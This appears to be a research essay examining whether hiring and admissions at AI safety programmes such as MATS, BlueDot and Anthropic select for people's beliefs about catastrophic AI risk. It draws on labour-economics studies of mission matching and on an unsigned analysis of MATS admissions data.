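At student groups, nearly all of the filtering probably happens before the interview. Yale's group admitted about half of the people it interviewed, and in one autumn round it admitted all of them. To get an interview, students had to learn that the group existed, care enough to apply and complete several small tasks. At NYU, hardly any of the students who said they wanted an effective altruism newsletter signed up for it.

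The number of people who drop out at each stage doesn't show how their beliefs differ, but other evidence offers some clues. Of the 123 alumni of BlueDot's 2022 course who were later working in AI safety, 103 were already in the field or wanted to join it before attending any sessions. The unscreened audience at the Harvard lecture also seems to have arrived far more worried than the general public.

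Organisers can also increase self-selection deliberately. A commenter on the Yale study asked about making the application so long that only the most interested people would finish it, then accepting almost everyone who did. Another replied that the group would be very keen, but that most members would have become involved anyway. An organiser from Israel added that high-potential people are often busy and may not want to read 20 articles about something they aren't sure they care about yet. A long form would look fair because the group would reject hardly anyone, but it would probably remove more doubters than an interview.

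BlueDot now screens more heavily than the student groups. The gap between applicants from LessWrong and LinkedIn shows that this screening has some effect, but even there self-selection probably matters more. BlueDot rejects somewhat more than half of its applicants, but those who apply have already chosen a course that BlueDot describes as a launchpad for a career in AI safety over other free courses on AI.

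## Application screening in fellowships: aptitude and stated concern

Fellowships have fewer places than courses and fund each one, so they reject far more people. MATS says it selects about 4 to 7% of applicants. On its advice page, it describes reducing catastrophic AI risks as its only goal and asks for people who are "genuinely committed" to the work rather than to a general career in AI. It also says applicants should know the main AI risk models (accounts of how AI could cause serious harm).

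These requirements concern motivation and knowledge, and neither sets a minimum risk estimate. Bea, who puts the risk at 2%, meets both. Ruth knows the risk models better than most fellows, but she would have to exaggerate her commitment. Viktor, who only wants the job, could appear to meet both.

### An unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions

Fellowships rarely publish data on whom they reject. The exception is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 short analyses dated 10 May and apparently based on MATS's records. It has no named author and isn't on MATS's website. MATS doesn't seem to have acknowledged it publicly.

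Some figures in the analysis agree with what MATS has published. It counts 126 offers, close to the 120 places MATS announced. The offers went to 5.7% of applicants, which is in the middle of the range on MATS's advice page. The analysis also lists mentors who appear on MATS's site.

But it contains mistakes. The text of *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a modest fall in the share of applicants with doctorates, while its table shows the share rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then dropping to 8%. Another part mentions a CLAUDE.md file, which gives instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI model may have done much of the work. The tables are probably more reliable than the commentary, but outsiders can't check either against the records.

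In the first stage of the summer 2026 round, applicants described their background and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the remaining applications. In the last stage, applicants chose "streams", each led by one or more mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. The table uses the counts in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

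| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 24% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 67% |

The first screen removed few people, but the language model also gave mentors recommendations about applicants. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that streams ranked 5.9% of the applicants the model strongly recommended, 2.1% of those it weakly recommended and under 1% of those it recommended rejecting. The paper takes this last figure as a sign that the model's rejections were accurate. However, mentors saw the recommendations before they chose, so some may simply have followed them.

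The largest cut came from the aptitude score. In the empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI systems, research skill made up half of this score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Research skill counted in full only if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted. MATS multiplied the research skill score by 0.85 for experience in an adjacent area and by 0.6 for experience in a distant one.

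Suppose two applicants both deserve 80 out of 100 on all three parts, but only one has directly relevant experience. That applicant gets 80 and the other gets 64. The formula is a reasonable way to find people who can start work quickly. But people who have worried about AI for years are more likely to have relevant experience, so the formula may favour them even though it doesn't score their beliefs.

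References may have a similar effect. In the analysis, references from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other type. These referees may be better judges of this kind of research, but applicants with such a reference have usually spent time among people who take the risk seriously.

### The risk-ranking score

MATS also asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with the mentors' choices but does not include the wording of the question or the reference ordering.

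| Applicants by score | Average score | Invited to a work test or ranked | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% |

Streams ranked about 64 applicants from the highest fifth and 17 from the lowest, so those in the highest fifth were about four times as likely to be ranked. If the ranked applicants were typical of their fifths, their average score was about 77, compared with 69 for all applicants. The applicants mentors wanted were therefore somewhat closer to the reference ordering than the average applicant, but many disagreed with parts of it.

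The analysis summarises this relationship with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly.

For example, suppose two ranked applicants score 80 and 60, and three unranked applicants score 70, 50 and 40. There are six pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant. The applicant with 80 beats all three unranked applicants and the one with 60 beats two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

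For all applicants, the risk-ranking score had an AUC of 0.646 (95% confidence interval 0.607 to 0.688). Someone who used it to guess which of two applicants a stream had ranked would be right about 65% of the time. Among empirical-track applicants who reached the last stage, the AUC was 0.612 (interval 0.562 to 0.661).

These figures don't establish the author's conclusion that the score matters mostly before the mentors' review, which low scorers tend not to reach. The AUC among finalists is 0.112 above chance, about three quarters of the 0.146 for all applicants, and the intervals overlap. The two figures also cover different tracks, and range restriction would lower the AUC among finalists even if mentors cared about the same things as earlier reviewers. The score may have mattered almost as much in the final choice as in the whole process.

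Other signs of involvement in AI safety were weaker predictors. The number of kinds of activity an applicant listed, such as courses or research programmes, had an AUC of only 0.525, making it a weaker predictor than the applicant's opinion about which risks come first. The number of years they had been involved had a higher AUC, 0.597, but only 1,235 applicants gave usable answers.

### Belief, knowledge or the expected answer

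A ranking of risks doesn't show how likely an applicant thinks each one is. Suppose one applicant gives AI takeover a 20% chance, an AI-assisted pandemic 10% and a permanent dictatorship 5%, while another gives them 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.005%. If both rank the risks by probability, they will submit the same list and get the same score, although the first thinks each risk is a thousand times as likely as the second does.

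The score may still partly measure belief. If the list mixed catastrophic risks with more familiar ones, such as biased algorithms or lost jobs, people who found extinction far-fetched would probably put it near the bottom. They would then score badly if the reference ordering put catastrophic risks first. If every item on the list was a catastrophic risk, a sceptic could score as well as anyone.

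The score may instead measure knowledge of the field. MATS (2026) described its ideal applicant for the summer round as someone whose understanding of AI safety research matches that of a person who has completed one of BlueDot's more specialised courses. Anyone who has taken such a course knows roughly which risks people in the field consider most important, whether or not they agree, while a talented physicist who became interested last month would have to guess.

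The score may instead measure skill at giving the expected answer. Viktor could work out the ordering from MATS's website and its mentors' research, or ask a chatbot. MATS bans language models from applications unless a form or test explicitly allows them, and it checks for their use, but a ranked list has no prose for a detector to examine.

Some experts would also lose points for honest disagreement. Nora Belrose, who worried more about permanent extreme inequality than about an AI takeover, would have scored lower if the reference ordering put takeover first.

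MATS could separate these explanations by asking for two rankings, the applicant's own and the one they think MATS would give. A newcomer would get the second wrong, while an informed dissenter like Belrose would get it right but give a different ranking as her own. Viktor and someone who sincerely agreed with MATS would each submit two identical lists, so MATS would also have to repeat the question in an anonymous survey after making its decisions. If many successful applicants then changed their own rankings, the original score partly measured their willingness to please.

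### Whether the score adds to aptitude

Applicants who know the field well may also be better researchers, so the risk-ranking score might just duplicate the aptitude score. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tests this on 791 finalists in the empirical track. Streams ranked 147 of them. (The analysis elsewhere counts only 638 such finalists, perhaps because it defines the stage differently.) The aptitude score alone had an AUC of 0.678. Adding the risk-ranking score raised it to 0.705, a gain of 0.028 before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.062.

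The interval includes zero, so the score may add nothing. None of the other extra measures clearly helped either. A test of research taste (judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing) had the largest gain, 0.051, but its interval also just included zero. The author concludes that the aptitude score already captures most of the information the additional measures could provide.

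But a gain of 0.028 is about what we should expect even if the risk-ranking score were unrelated to aptitude. If both scores are normally distributed with the same spread among ranked and unranked applicants, two independent signals with AUCs of 0.678 and 0.612 would have a combined AUC of 0.706, close to the observed 0.705. The best guess is therefore that, among finalists with equal aptitude scores, mentors tended to prefer those whose rankings were closer to the reference, though the sample is too small to rule out no effect.

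This preference may not be deliberate. The analysis doesn't show whether mentors saw the risk-ranking scores. Mentors may have preferred research proposals from applicants who thought about risks as they did, or those applicants may have written better proposals because they knew the field.

The analysis recommends keeping the score as a low-effort screen and refers to a memo by Chris Ackerman that argues for filtering fellows more aggressively on AI safety. The table of fifths shows roughly what effect a stricter rule would have. If MATS had automatically rejected the lowest fifth, it would have had 449 fewer applications to assess but lost about 17 of the 188 scored applicants whom mentors wanted. If it had rejected the lowest two fifths, it would have lost about 40, more than a fifth of them. MATS might not miss these people if they were careless or had little interest in AI safety, but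 if they were newcomers or informed dissenters, it would be rejecting people its own mentors had chosen despite their unusual views.

### Why mentors' later ratings can't settle the question

MATS used a coding test called CodeSignal for several years. According to the overview of an analysis of the test, scores predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The overview therefore recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

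Nobody could run the same check on the risk-ranking score in May, because the summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet. When the ratings arrive, they will be a poor test. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, and the analysis in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* averages the four. If MATS selects people for mission alignment and mentors then rate them highly on it, that shows at most that the screening identified mission-aligned applicants.

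Suppose stricter screening raises fellows' ratings for AI safety knowledge and mission alignment by two points each but has no effect on their research. Their average rating would rise by one point, and the screening would appear to have produced better fellows.

Removing the mission alignment rating wouldn't fully solve this problem. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that fellows rated highly on one dimension tend to be rated highly on the others, with a single factor accounting for 60 to 69% of the variation in each of four cohorts. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every rating. The best fellows may also actually be better at everything, and the ratings can't show how much each explanation contributes. If there is a halo effect, a mentor who likes a fellow's views on AI risk may also rate her experiments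 more generously.

Application data also predicted the ratings poorly, explaining 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three earlier cohorts, with 55 to 67 fellows in each calculation. The two higher figures are probably inflated, since a model with several predictors and so few people will fit some of the noise. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, though the data for two of them included reviewers' scores for applicants' AI safety motivation. These results are hard to interpret because only admitted applicants received ratings, a problem known as range restriction.

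MATS may have better evidence in its own files. Fellows can apply to extend their research by 6 to 12 months, and MATS decides partly through double-blind review of the work they produced in the main programme. If fellows with high risk-ranking scores did better in these reviews than fellows with low scores and equal aptitude, that would be some evidence that the question identifies better researchers. Reviewers might still favour projects on the risks they consider most important, but they wouldn't know whose work they were reading, so a fellow's enthusiasm in person wouldn't influence them.

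### What current applications ask for

The Anthropic Fellows Program is run by an AI company rather than a nonprofit, and it is partly a route to a job there. Anthropic reports that the program has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and that over 35% of those from past cohorts joined the company to work full time on AI safety.

Anthropic has changed the wording of its fellowship criteria over time. In its 2024 announcement, it welcomed newcomers with exceptional technical ability and "a genuine commitment to / interest in" developing safe AI. By January 2026, the first criterion it listed was being motivated by reducing catastrophic risks. The current page emphasizes the ability to carry out research over credentials. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice to engineering students, gives the main requirements as strong Python programming and an interest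 in the company's mission of reducing potentially catastrophic consequences of AI. It is easier for an applicant who doubts these risks to honestly claim an interest in the mission than a genuine commitment to it.

MATS has also changed its application for winter 2027, asking for two long answers and adding a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Its description of the application doesn't mention ranking risks. Applicants to the MATS Residency must say what they would do if they didn't get a place.

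The table sorts these requirements by what applicants mainly need to meet them. It also includes the LSE group's question about changing one's mind, because the fellowships' published criteria contain nothing like it.

| Requirement or question | Programme | Mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a list of AI risks | MATS, summer 2026 | knowledge or belief, but no estimate |
| Know the field as well as someone who has taken a BlueDot course | MATS, summer 2026 | knowledge |
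| Reasoning test | MATS, winter 2027 | skill |
| Work sample | MATS Residency | skill |
| What would you do without a place? | MATS Residency | motivation |
| Motivated by reducing catastrophic risks | Anthropic Fellows, January 2026 | motivation |
| Strong Python programming | Anthropic Fellows, current | skill |
| Describe a time when evidence changed your mind | LSE student group | openness |

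None of these programmes asks for a risk estimate, so none can directly reject people for having a low one. But questions about motivation still favour some beliefs about risk, because someone can be motivated by reducing catastrophic risks only if she thinks there is a risk worth reducing. Bea can truthfully claim this motivation with an estimate of 2%, while Ruth can't because she would do the same research if the risk were zero. These criteria therefore come closest to selecting for willingness to act, if applicants answer honestly.

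The Residency's question about applicants' alternatives is harder to classify. An applicant who would otherwise take a well-paid job building AI products may seem less committed than one who would keep doing safety research without pay. But a programme that wants to change what people do gains more from the first applicant, since the second would do the work anyway. Callum has already turned down a better-paid job, but he can't tell whether he should mention it because he doesn't know how MATS scores the answers.

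Application screening largely leaves out openness. MATS lists willingness to revise or abandon initial ideas among the traits of fellows who thrive, but in a passage about handling open-ended research. Its reasoning test may come closer to testing openness, because someone who can't work with probabilities will struggle to update a risk estimate correctly. However, a test question usually gives the strength of the evidence, and people who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about that strength (L in the earlier notation). A sceptic and a believer could therefore both get full marks without their views on AI risk ever getting closer.

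MATS asks policy applicants for different skills: strong writing, an understanding of how government works and enough technical literacy to engage with AI. It also values experience in areas such as national security or nuclear policy. People with this experience may never have heard the usual arguments about AI, so their knowledge of the field is a particularly unreliable sign of their openness to them.

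### A hundred mentors and many different filters

Each stream sets its own requirements, and an applicant needs acceptance from only one. For summer 2026, the Alignment Research Center, which studies mathematical explanations of neural networks, wanted fellows with a strong maths background who would be excited by its research direction. Ruth could honestly apply to that stream. Arthur Conmy's stream, which evaluates methods for understanding what happens inside AI models, listed motivation to use this work for AI safety as helpful. Another stream was described as suited to people already interested in the field.

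Many of the questions at this stage are about research. For one stream on MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* page, applicants either narrow a project suggested by the mentors to a more specific question or propose their own. This tests whether they can find a tractable problem. It may also favour those who agree with the mentors about what the problem is, since the stream is about ways to stop AI from gradually taking economic power away from people. An applicant who doubts that this will happen could still write a good proposal for testing it, and a mentor who values openness might rank her first.

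Fellows seem to vary in how much they think about AI catastrophe. Some people in the field complain that many recent MATS fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk, though MATS's leadership disputes this. If the complaint is even partly right, some mentors choose fellows mainly for their research ability, and a strong programmer can get a place without being especially worried about AI.

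## Mission matching: why organisations hire people who share their purpose

A mentor who picks the strongest programmer, regardless of that person's views on catastrophe, is treating the fellowship as an ordinary research job. Charities, campaigns and government agencies often also want staff who share their purpose. Economists use the term "mission matching" for pairing workers with organisations whose purpose they value, and their main argument for it is that people who care about the result work harder for less money. The argument doesn't require workers and employers to agree about facts, but in AI safety, hiring on this basis can still favour people with high risk estimates.

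### A model of pay and purpose

*Competition and incentives with motivated agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries and can reward only success. A simplified version shows the main result.

A worker chooses how hard to try, which sets the probability e that a project succeeds. The burden of her effort, in tiredness and lost evenings, is e²/2, so each extra bit of effort adds more than the last. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds 0.005, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.055. Success is worth π to the employer, who pays the worker a bonus b if the project succeeds. Success is also worth θ to a worker who values the mission, and θ is zero for one who cares only about money.

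On average the worker gains e(b + θ) − e²/2. A small increase in effort raises her expected reward at the rate b + θ and the burden of that effort at the rate e. She increases her effort until the two rates are equal, so e = b + θ.

The employer keeps π − b from each success, so it gains (b + θ)(π − b) on average. A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer a smaller share of it. Suppose π is 0.8 and the worker's θ is 0.4. With no bonus, she succeeds 40% of the time and the employer gains 0.32. With a bonus of 0.2, she succeeds 60% of the time and the employer gains 0.36. A bonus of 0.4 raises her success rate to 80%, but the employer's gain falls back to 0.32. The best bonus is halfway between the two values at which the employer would gain nothing, −θ and π, so b = (π − θ)/2.

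| | Matched worker (θ = 0.4) | Indifferent worker (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Best bonus | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of success | 60% | 40% |
| Employer's average gain | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Worker's average gain | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The matched worker succeeds 50% more often than the indifferent one, for half the bonus. The employer gains more than twice as much by hiring her, and would prefer her even to a somewhat more capable person who didn't care about the mission.

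These figures leave out the worker's outside option, which is what she could get elsewhere. Suppose another job would be worth 0.1 to either worker. The matched worker would take the mission job, but the indifferent one would turn it down unless the employer added a fixed salary of at least 0.02. Low pay can therefore filter applicants by θ before anyone reads an application.

In the model, θ covers any reason for wanting the project to succeed. Ruth, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% and enjoys the research problems, could have as high a θ as someone who is very worried about catastrophe. But she and her employer would have to mean the same thing by success. If she counts an elegant result as a success and her employer counts only a safer AI system, she may put her effort into the wrong part of the project.

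### Sharing a value and sharing a belief

People can share values and still disagree about facts, as when two doctors care equally about their patients but disagree about whether a drug works. People can also want the same job for different reasons. Bea and Callum both want to work on AI risk, but Bea thinks the stakes justify the work even if the risk is only 2%, while Callum would have gone elsewhere if he had thought the risk was that low. An employer should prefer Bea if it wants staff who share its values, and Callum if it wants staff who share its alarm.

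Employers may have reason to want shared beliefs even when everyone has the same values. Van den Steen (2005), in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, argues that when performance depends on the right decisions, people prefer colleagues who share their assumptions because they expect those colleagues to "do the right thing".

Suppose a research manager must let a new employee choose between two projects. Only one project will work, and the manager is 70% sure it's the first. Two candidates are equally able and equally keen to prevent a catastrophe, but one would choose the first project and the other the second. The manager therefore gives the first candidate a 70% chance of success and the second 30%. If success is worth 0.8, that 40-point difference is worth 0.32, so the manager should be willing to give up as much as 0.32 to hire the candidate who agrees with him.

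An outsider who thinks the projects equally promising would expect both candidates to succeed half the time and wouldn't pay anything for agreement. This is the intuition behind Van den Steen's result that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in having staff who think alike. The manager expects the second candidate to waste the money, so he isn't being narrow-minded in preferring the first, and if his 70% is well founded, he is also right.

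A manager would care less about agreement if he could tell the employee which project to choose. Van den Steen predicts that beliefs will be most uniform in older, successful firms whose employees make important decisions, and more uniform among the more important employees within a firm. This implies that an AI safety organisation will care more about its research director's risk estimate than its accountant's. The model also predicts that managers will be especially selective about early hires, because those hires affect which beliefs are common in the organisation later. At a nonprofit that grows from three people to twelve within a year, as Kairos did, the first three can influence most of the later appointments.

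Colleagues may also come to agree after they are hired, because they learn from the same experience. Suppose one colleague expects an experimental method to work 20% of the time and another expects 80%, each with as much confidence as ten trials would give them. They then watch 90 trials together, and the method works in half of them. Their estimates move to 47% and 53%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to six.

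Shared learning of this kind probably has less effect on estimates of catastrophic risk. Colleagues at an AI safety organisation can observe hundreds of experiments, but they have no series of catastrophes and near-catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. They can learn together which training methods fail and still disagree about what those failures imply for the risk of human extinction. If their risk estimates are all similar anyway, hiring and the influence of one another's opinions become more likely explanations.

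In Van den Steen's theory, a shared culture can be a side effect of decisions people make for other reasons. An organisation may therefore end up with uniform views on AI risk even if nobody there wants uniformity and its managers have only tried to hire people with good judgement.

### Why an agency may want biased staff

Some employers may do best with staff whose views differ from their own in a particular direction. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, considers officials who work hard because they care about the job rather than because of the pay, and concludes that they should be biased. Sometimes the best official favours her clients more than her employer does. A social worker devoted to the families she visits, for example, may spend longer finding them help than a neutral colleague would. But in a range of agencies, officials biased against their clients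 produce better results. A tax inspector who suspects everyone may check returns that a friendlier inspector would accept.

A team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities might want pessimists for the same reason. Someone who expects to find a dangerous ability will probably keep looking after a neutral tester has given up, and once she finds it, sceptical colleagues can repeat the test. Pessimism would do more harm in someone who forecasts the probability of extinction, because nobody can check her forecast in time to correct it. Whether a high estimate of risk makes someone a better employee therefore depends on how easily others can check her work.

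Prendergast also shows that self-selection need not bring in people with the right bias. An earlier draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004) describes the likely result as "bifurcated", because the job attracts both the people the agency most wants to employ and those it least wants. A tax office could attract people who hate fraud and people who want to go easy on it, since both care more than most about the inspector's powers. An AI regulator might similarly attract applicants who want to slow the industry down and others who want to protect it. An employer that fears this has a reason to screen for motivation even when every applicant seems passionate about the subject.

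### Experiments on mission and effort

Workers choose their employers, which makes it hard to measure how much a shared mission increases effort. A hard-working campaign volunteer might work hard anywhere. *Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2016) avoided this problem by surveying people about which organisations they supported, then randomly assigning them to do real work for an organisation whose mission either matched or conflicted with their views. The experiment also varied whether people received performance pay.

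People who worked for the political candidate they didn't support did 43% less work, according to a summary by IZA, the labour economics institute that published an early version of the paper. Performance pay narrowed the gap considerably.

The 43% figure overstates what an employer would lose by hiring someone indifferent. A person who has to help the opposing candidate may want the work to fail, which in the model means that θ is negative. If opposition discourages people as much as support encourages them, an indifferent worker would fall halfway between the two groups and do about 21% less than a matched one. Hardly anyone who doubts catastrophic risk wants a catastrophe, so the lower figure better estimates what an AI safety organisation would lose by hiring a doubter who took the job for the salary. Ruth, who likes the problems, might do as much as a matched worker.

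Under the model e = b + θ, a given bonus should increase everyone's effort by the same amount, but Carpenter and Gong found that performance pay mostly affected mismatched workers, who seemed to treat money as a substitute for the mission. The matched workers may already have been working about as fast as they could.

In *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, Gerhards (2013) got a similar result online with employees of a humanitarian nonprofit. At every piece rate (a payment for each unit of output), they chose to put in more effort when the project matched their mission. She also found evidence that high payments crowded out their motivation, which the simple model does not allow for. Large bonuses could therefore be a poor use of money for an employer with committed staff.

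Workers may also care about their employer's motives. The experiment in *What drives motivated agents* found that people cared mostly about working for someone who shared their support for a mission, rather than about working for the mission itself. If the same is true in AI safety, a worried researcher would put less effort into the same project under a manager who thought the danger was imaginary. Managers would then have a reason to sound convinced in front of their staff, as applicants do in front of managers.

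These experiments measure effort, but research depends at least as much on judgement about what to try. If an experiment can't answer the question, an enthusiastic researcher who works much harder on it will mostly waste more computer time.

According to IZA's summary, a nonprofit on a tight budget benefits from mission matching because its staff work hard without extra pay, while a richer organisation can pay for effort from people who don't share its mission. If this applies to AI safety, small nonprofits should depend more on believers than well-funded AI companies do, and their staff should give higher estimates of AI risk. Nobody seems to have published surveys of both groups that would test this.

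### Recruiting health workers in Zambia

Employers with a mission often worry that good pay and prospects will attract the wrong people. A large field experiment in Zambia tested this. According to the American Economic Association, churches and charities there had long provided basic health information and support where the state didn't, and in 2010 the government began hiring professional community health assistants.

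For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment within the national recruitment drive. The advertisements emphasised career opportunities in randomly chosen districts and service to the community elsewhere. Everyone hired got the same job, so any difference between the two groups' later work should come from who applied and who was selected.

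The career advertisements did attract applicants who were on average less prosocial, meaning less motivated to help others, but only among the less talented. Near the cut-off for getting the job, the additional applicants the advertisements brought in were more talented and just as prosocial, and the health service hired them.

A pool of applicants can become less prosocial on average without the people hired becoming less prosocial. Suppose 100 people apply, with an average prosociality of 7 out of 10 at every level of talent. A career advertisement then attracts 40 more people: 10 who are talented and average 7, and 30 who are less talented and average 4. The pool's average falls to 6.4. If the employer hires only talented people, its new staff still average 7, and it has ten more talented candidates to choose from.

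The health workers recruited with career advertisements also did better at the job. In a draft of the study, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016) reported that these workers made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. More women in their areas gave birth in health facilities, more children were immunised, and the share of children who were underweight fell by five percentage points. The published article reports a 25% decrease in child malnutrition. A fall of five percentage points would be a 25% decrease if about 20% of children in the comparison areas had been underweight.

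James Wintrup later used the trial to illustrate the pitfalls of randomised experiments, including the harm they can do. Ashraf and colleagues replied that his critique rested on misunderstandings.

The experiment suggests that an AI safety employer shouldn't reject higher salaries just because they would make its average applicant less committed. It should look instead at the applicants it would hire. The people hired through the career advertisements were as prosocial as the others, so the experiment doesn't show that commitment is unimportant.

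But the comparison with AI safety is imperfect, because applicants in Zambia had no reason to doubt that children were going hungry. They differed in how much they wanted to help, not in whether they thought there was a problem. A higher salary at an AI safety organisation could attract talented people who are just as altruistic as its present staff but think the risk is much lower. The organisation would then have to decide whether to hire people who share its values but not its beliefs about risk.

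### Political alignment in the US civil service

At any given time between 1997 and 2019, a sizeable share of career civil servants in the American federal government were ideologically misaligned with their political leaders. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) found this by combining federal personnel records with voter registration data. Political appointees came and went with the party in power, but career civil servants showed no such cycle.

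Spenkuch and colleagues then examined officials who oversee government contracts. They compared the same official's work before and after the presidency changed hands, so lasting differences in ability between Democrats and Republicans couldn't explain the result. In the working-paper version, they found that when officials were misaligned with the president, cost overruns on their contracts were 8% higher than the mean overrun. For example, if the average contract ran 10% over budget, one overseen by a misaligned official would run 10.8% over.

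They interpret this as a loss of morale among misaligned officials. But party registration reflects both values and beliefs about what works, so the study can't show which kind of disagreement reduces motivation. An official might care less about the new administration's goals, or might share them but expect its policies to fail.

The penalty looks small next to the 43% in Carpenter and Gong's experiment, though the two studies measured different things. A contracting official who dislikes the president still has a salary, a career and professional standards to keep her working. Sceptics employed in AI safety would have most of the same reasons to do their jobs well.

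The working paper also found that Democrats, the largest group in the civil service, were more overrepresented at higher ranks, but that differences in measured characteristics largely explained their faster progress. Similarly, if senior people at an AI safety organisation have higher risk estimates than junior ones, their managers may have promoted them for experience or skill that happens to be more common among people worried about AI risk, rather than for their beliefs.

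### When the mission depends on a disputed probability

A worker's θ in AI safety depends partly on p, her estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Let v be the value she would place on the project's success if catastrophe were otherwise certain. In the simplest case, θ = v × p. Someone with a v of 2 and a p of 20% has a θ of 0.4, and so does someone with a v of 20 and a p of 2%. Both would succeed 60% of the time in the model above, and their employer couldn't tell from their work which of them had the higher risk estimate.

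An employer that tries to select for motivation may therefore select for risk estimates by accident. Suppose 1,000 people apply. Half have a v of 1 and half have a v of 2. In each half, 250 people put the risk at 2% and 250 put it at 20%.

| v | Risk estimate | θ | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.40 | 250 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 250 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.04 | 250 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 250 |

If the employer hires the 500 most motivated people, all of them will put the risk at 20%, and the average estimate will rise from 11% among applicants to 20% among staff. The employer wanted people who care more about the mission, but the average v will still be 1.5.

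This happens because the risk estimates differ by a factor of ten and v only by a factor of two. If some applicants had cared twenty times as much as others, the 500 most motivated would have been those who cared most, and their average risk estimate would have stayed at 11%. Real risk estimates can differ by much more than a factor of ten. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned and sceptical forecasters ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%, a factor of more than 160. Nobody has measured v on a comparable scale, but it would have to vary by a similar factor to have as much influence on who gets hired.

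But motivation probably isn't proportional to risk estimates. Of the NYU students who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, nearly half didn't consider reducing the risk a global priority. If a person's motivation depends mainly on whether she sees the problem as hers to solve, selecting for motivation would raise the average risk estimate by less than the formula implies.

People with the highest risk estimates may also have low motivation, because workers need to believe that their project can help. Suppose one applicant puts the risk at 20% and thinks success would remove a tenth of it, or two percentage points. Another puts the risk at 90% but thinks success would remove only a hundredth of it, or 0.9 points. If they care equally about preventing a catastrophe, the first applicant's θ is more than twice the second's. Mission matching therefore favours people who think catastrophe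 is likely but still preventable, and may exclude fatalists as well as sceptics.

An employer can end up with staff who overestimate the risk even if its applicants are right on average. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and ten equally able and caring people apply, five of whom put it at 5% and five at 15%, so that their average is correct. If the employer hires the five with the highest θ, it will hire the five who put the risk at 15%, even if no interviewer asks for anyone's estimate.

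Good news about AI could then create a problem for the employer by reducing a worker's effort. If new evidence halved her risk estimate from 20% to 10%, her θ would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. With the same bonus of 0.2, she would succeed 40% of the time instead of 60%. An employer who accepted the evidence would also value the project less and might be content with the lower success rate. One who didn't accept it would have to pay her more for the same effort or persuade her that the danger was as great as before.

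An employer who wants to select for values but not beliefs could ask applicants whether they would still want the job if they came to think the risk was 2%. This compares everyone at the same p, so only v varies. Bea could honestly say yes, and Callum would have to say no. Viktor, who only wants the job, would also say yes, so the employer would still need to check whether the answer was sincere.

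## How AI safety employers judge mission alignment

An employer judges a person to be mission-aligned if it believes they share its purpose and will act on it. Most AI safety employers want mission-aligned people, but few explain how they identify them. More is known about Anthropic than about the others, because candidates have discussed its interviews with journalists and each other.

### Anthropic's culture interview

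Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (August 2026). One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered only a general question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which could explain the difference.

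Nearly all of this comes from people Axios didn't name. One account is an anonymous post on the workplace site Blind. Its writer admitted they would not be happy with a stock price of zero and thought the interviewer disliked the answer, but one candidate's impression is not enough to establish how Anthropic scores the question.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company had a culture interview "since day one", but two former employees told Axios that the stock question was added later. Posts on Blind suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. He told a podcast in February 2026 that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture, according to Fortune.

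*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) lists base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, before any shares. Anthropic can't rely on low pay to deter people who don't care about its mission, so it has to assess their motivation another way.

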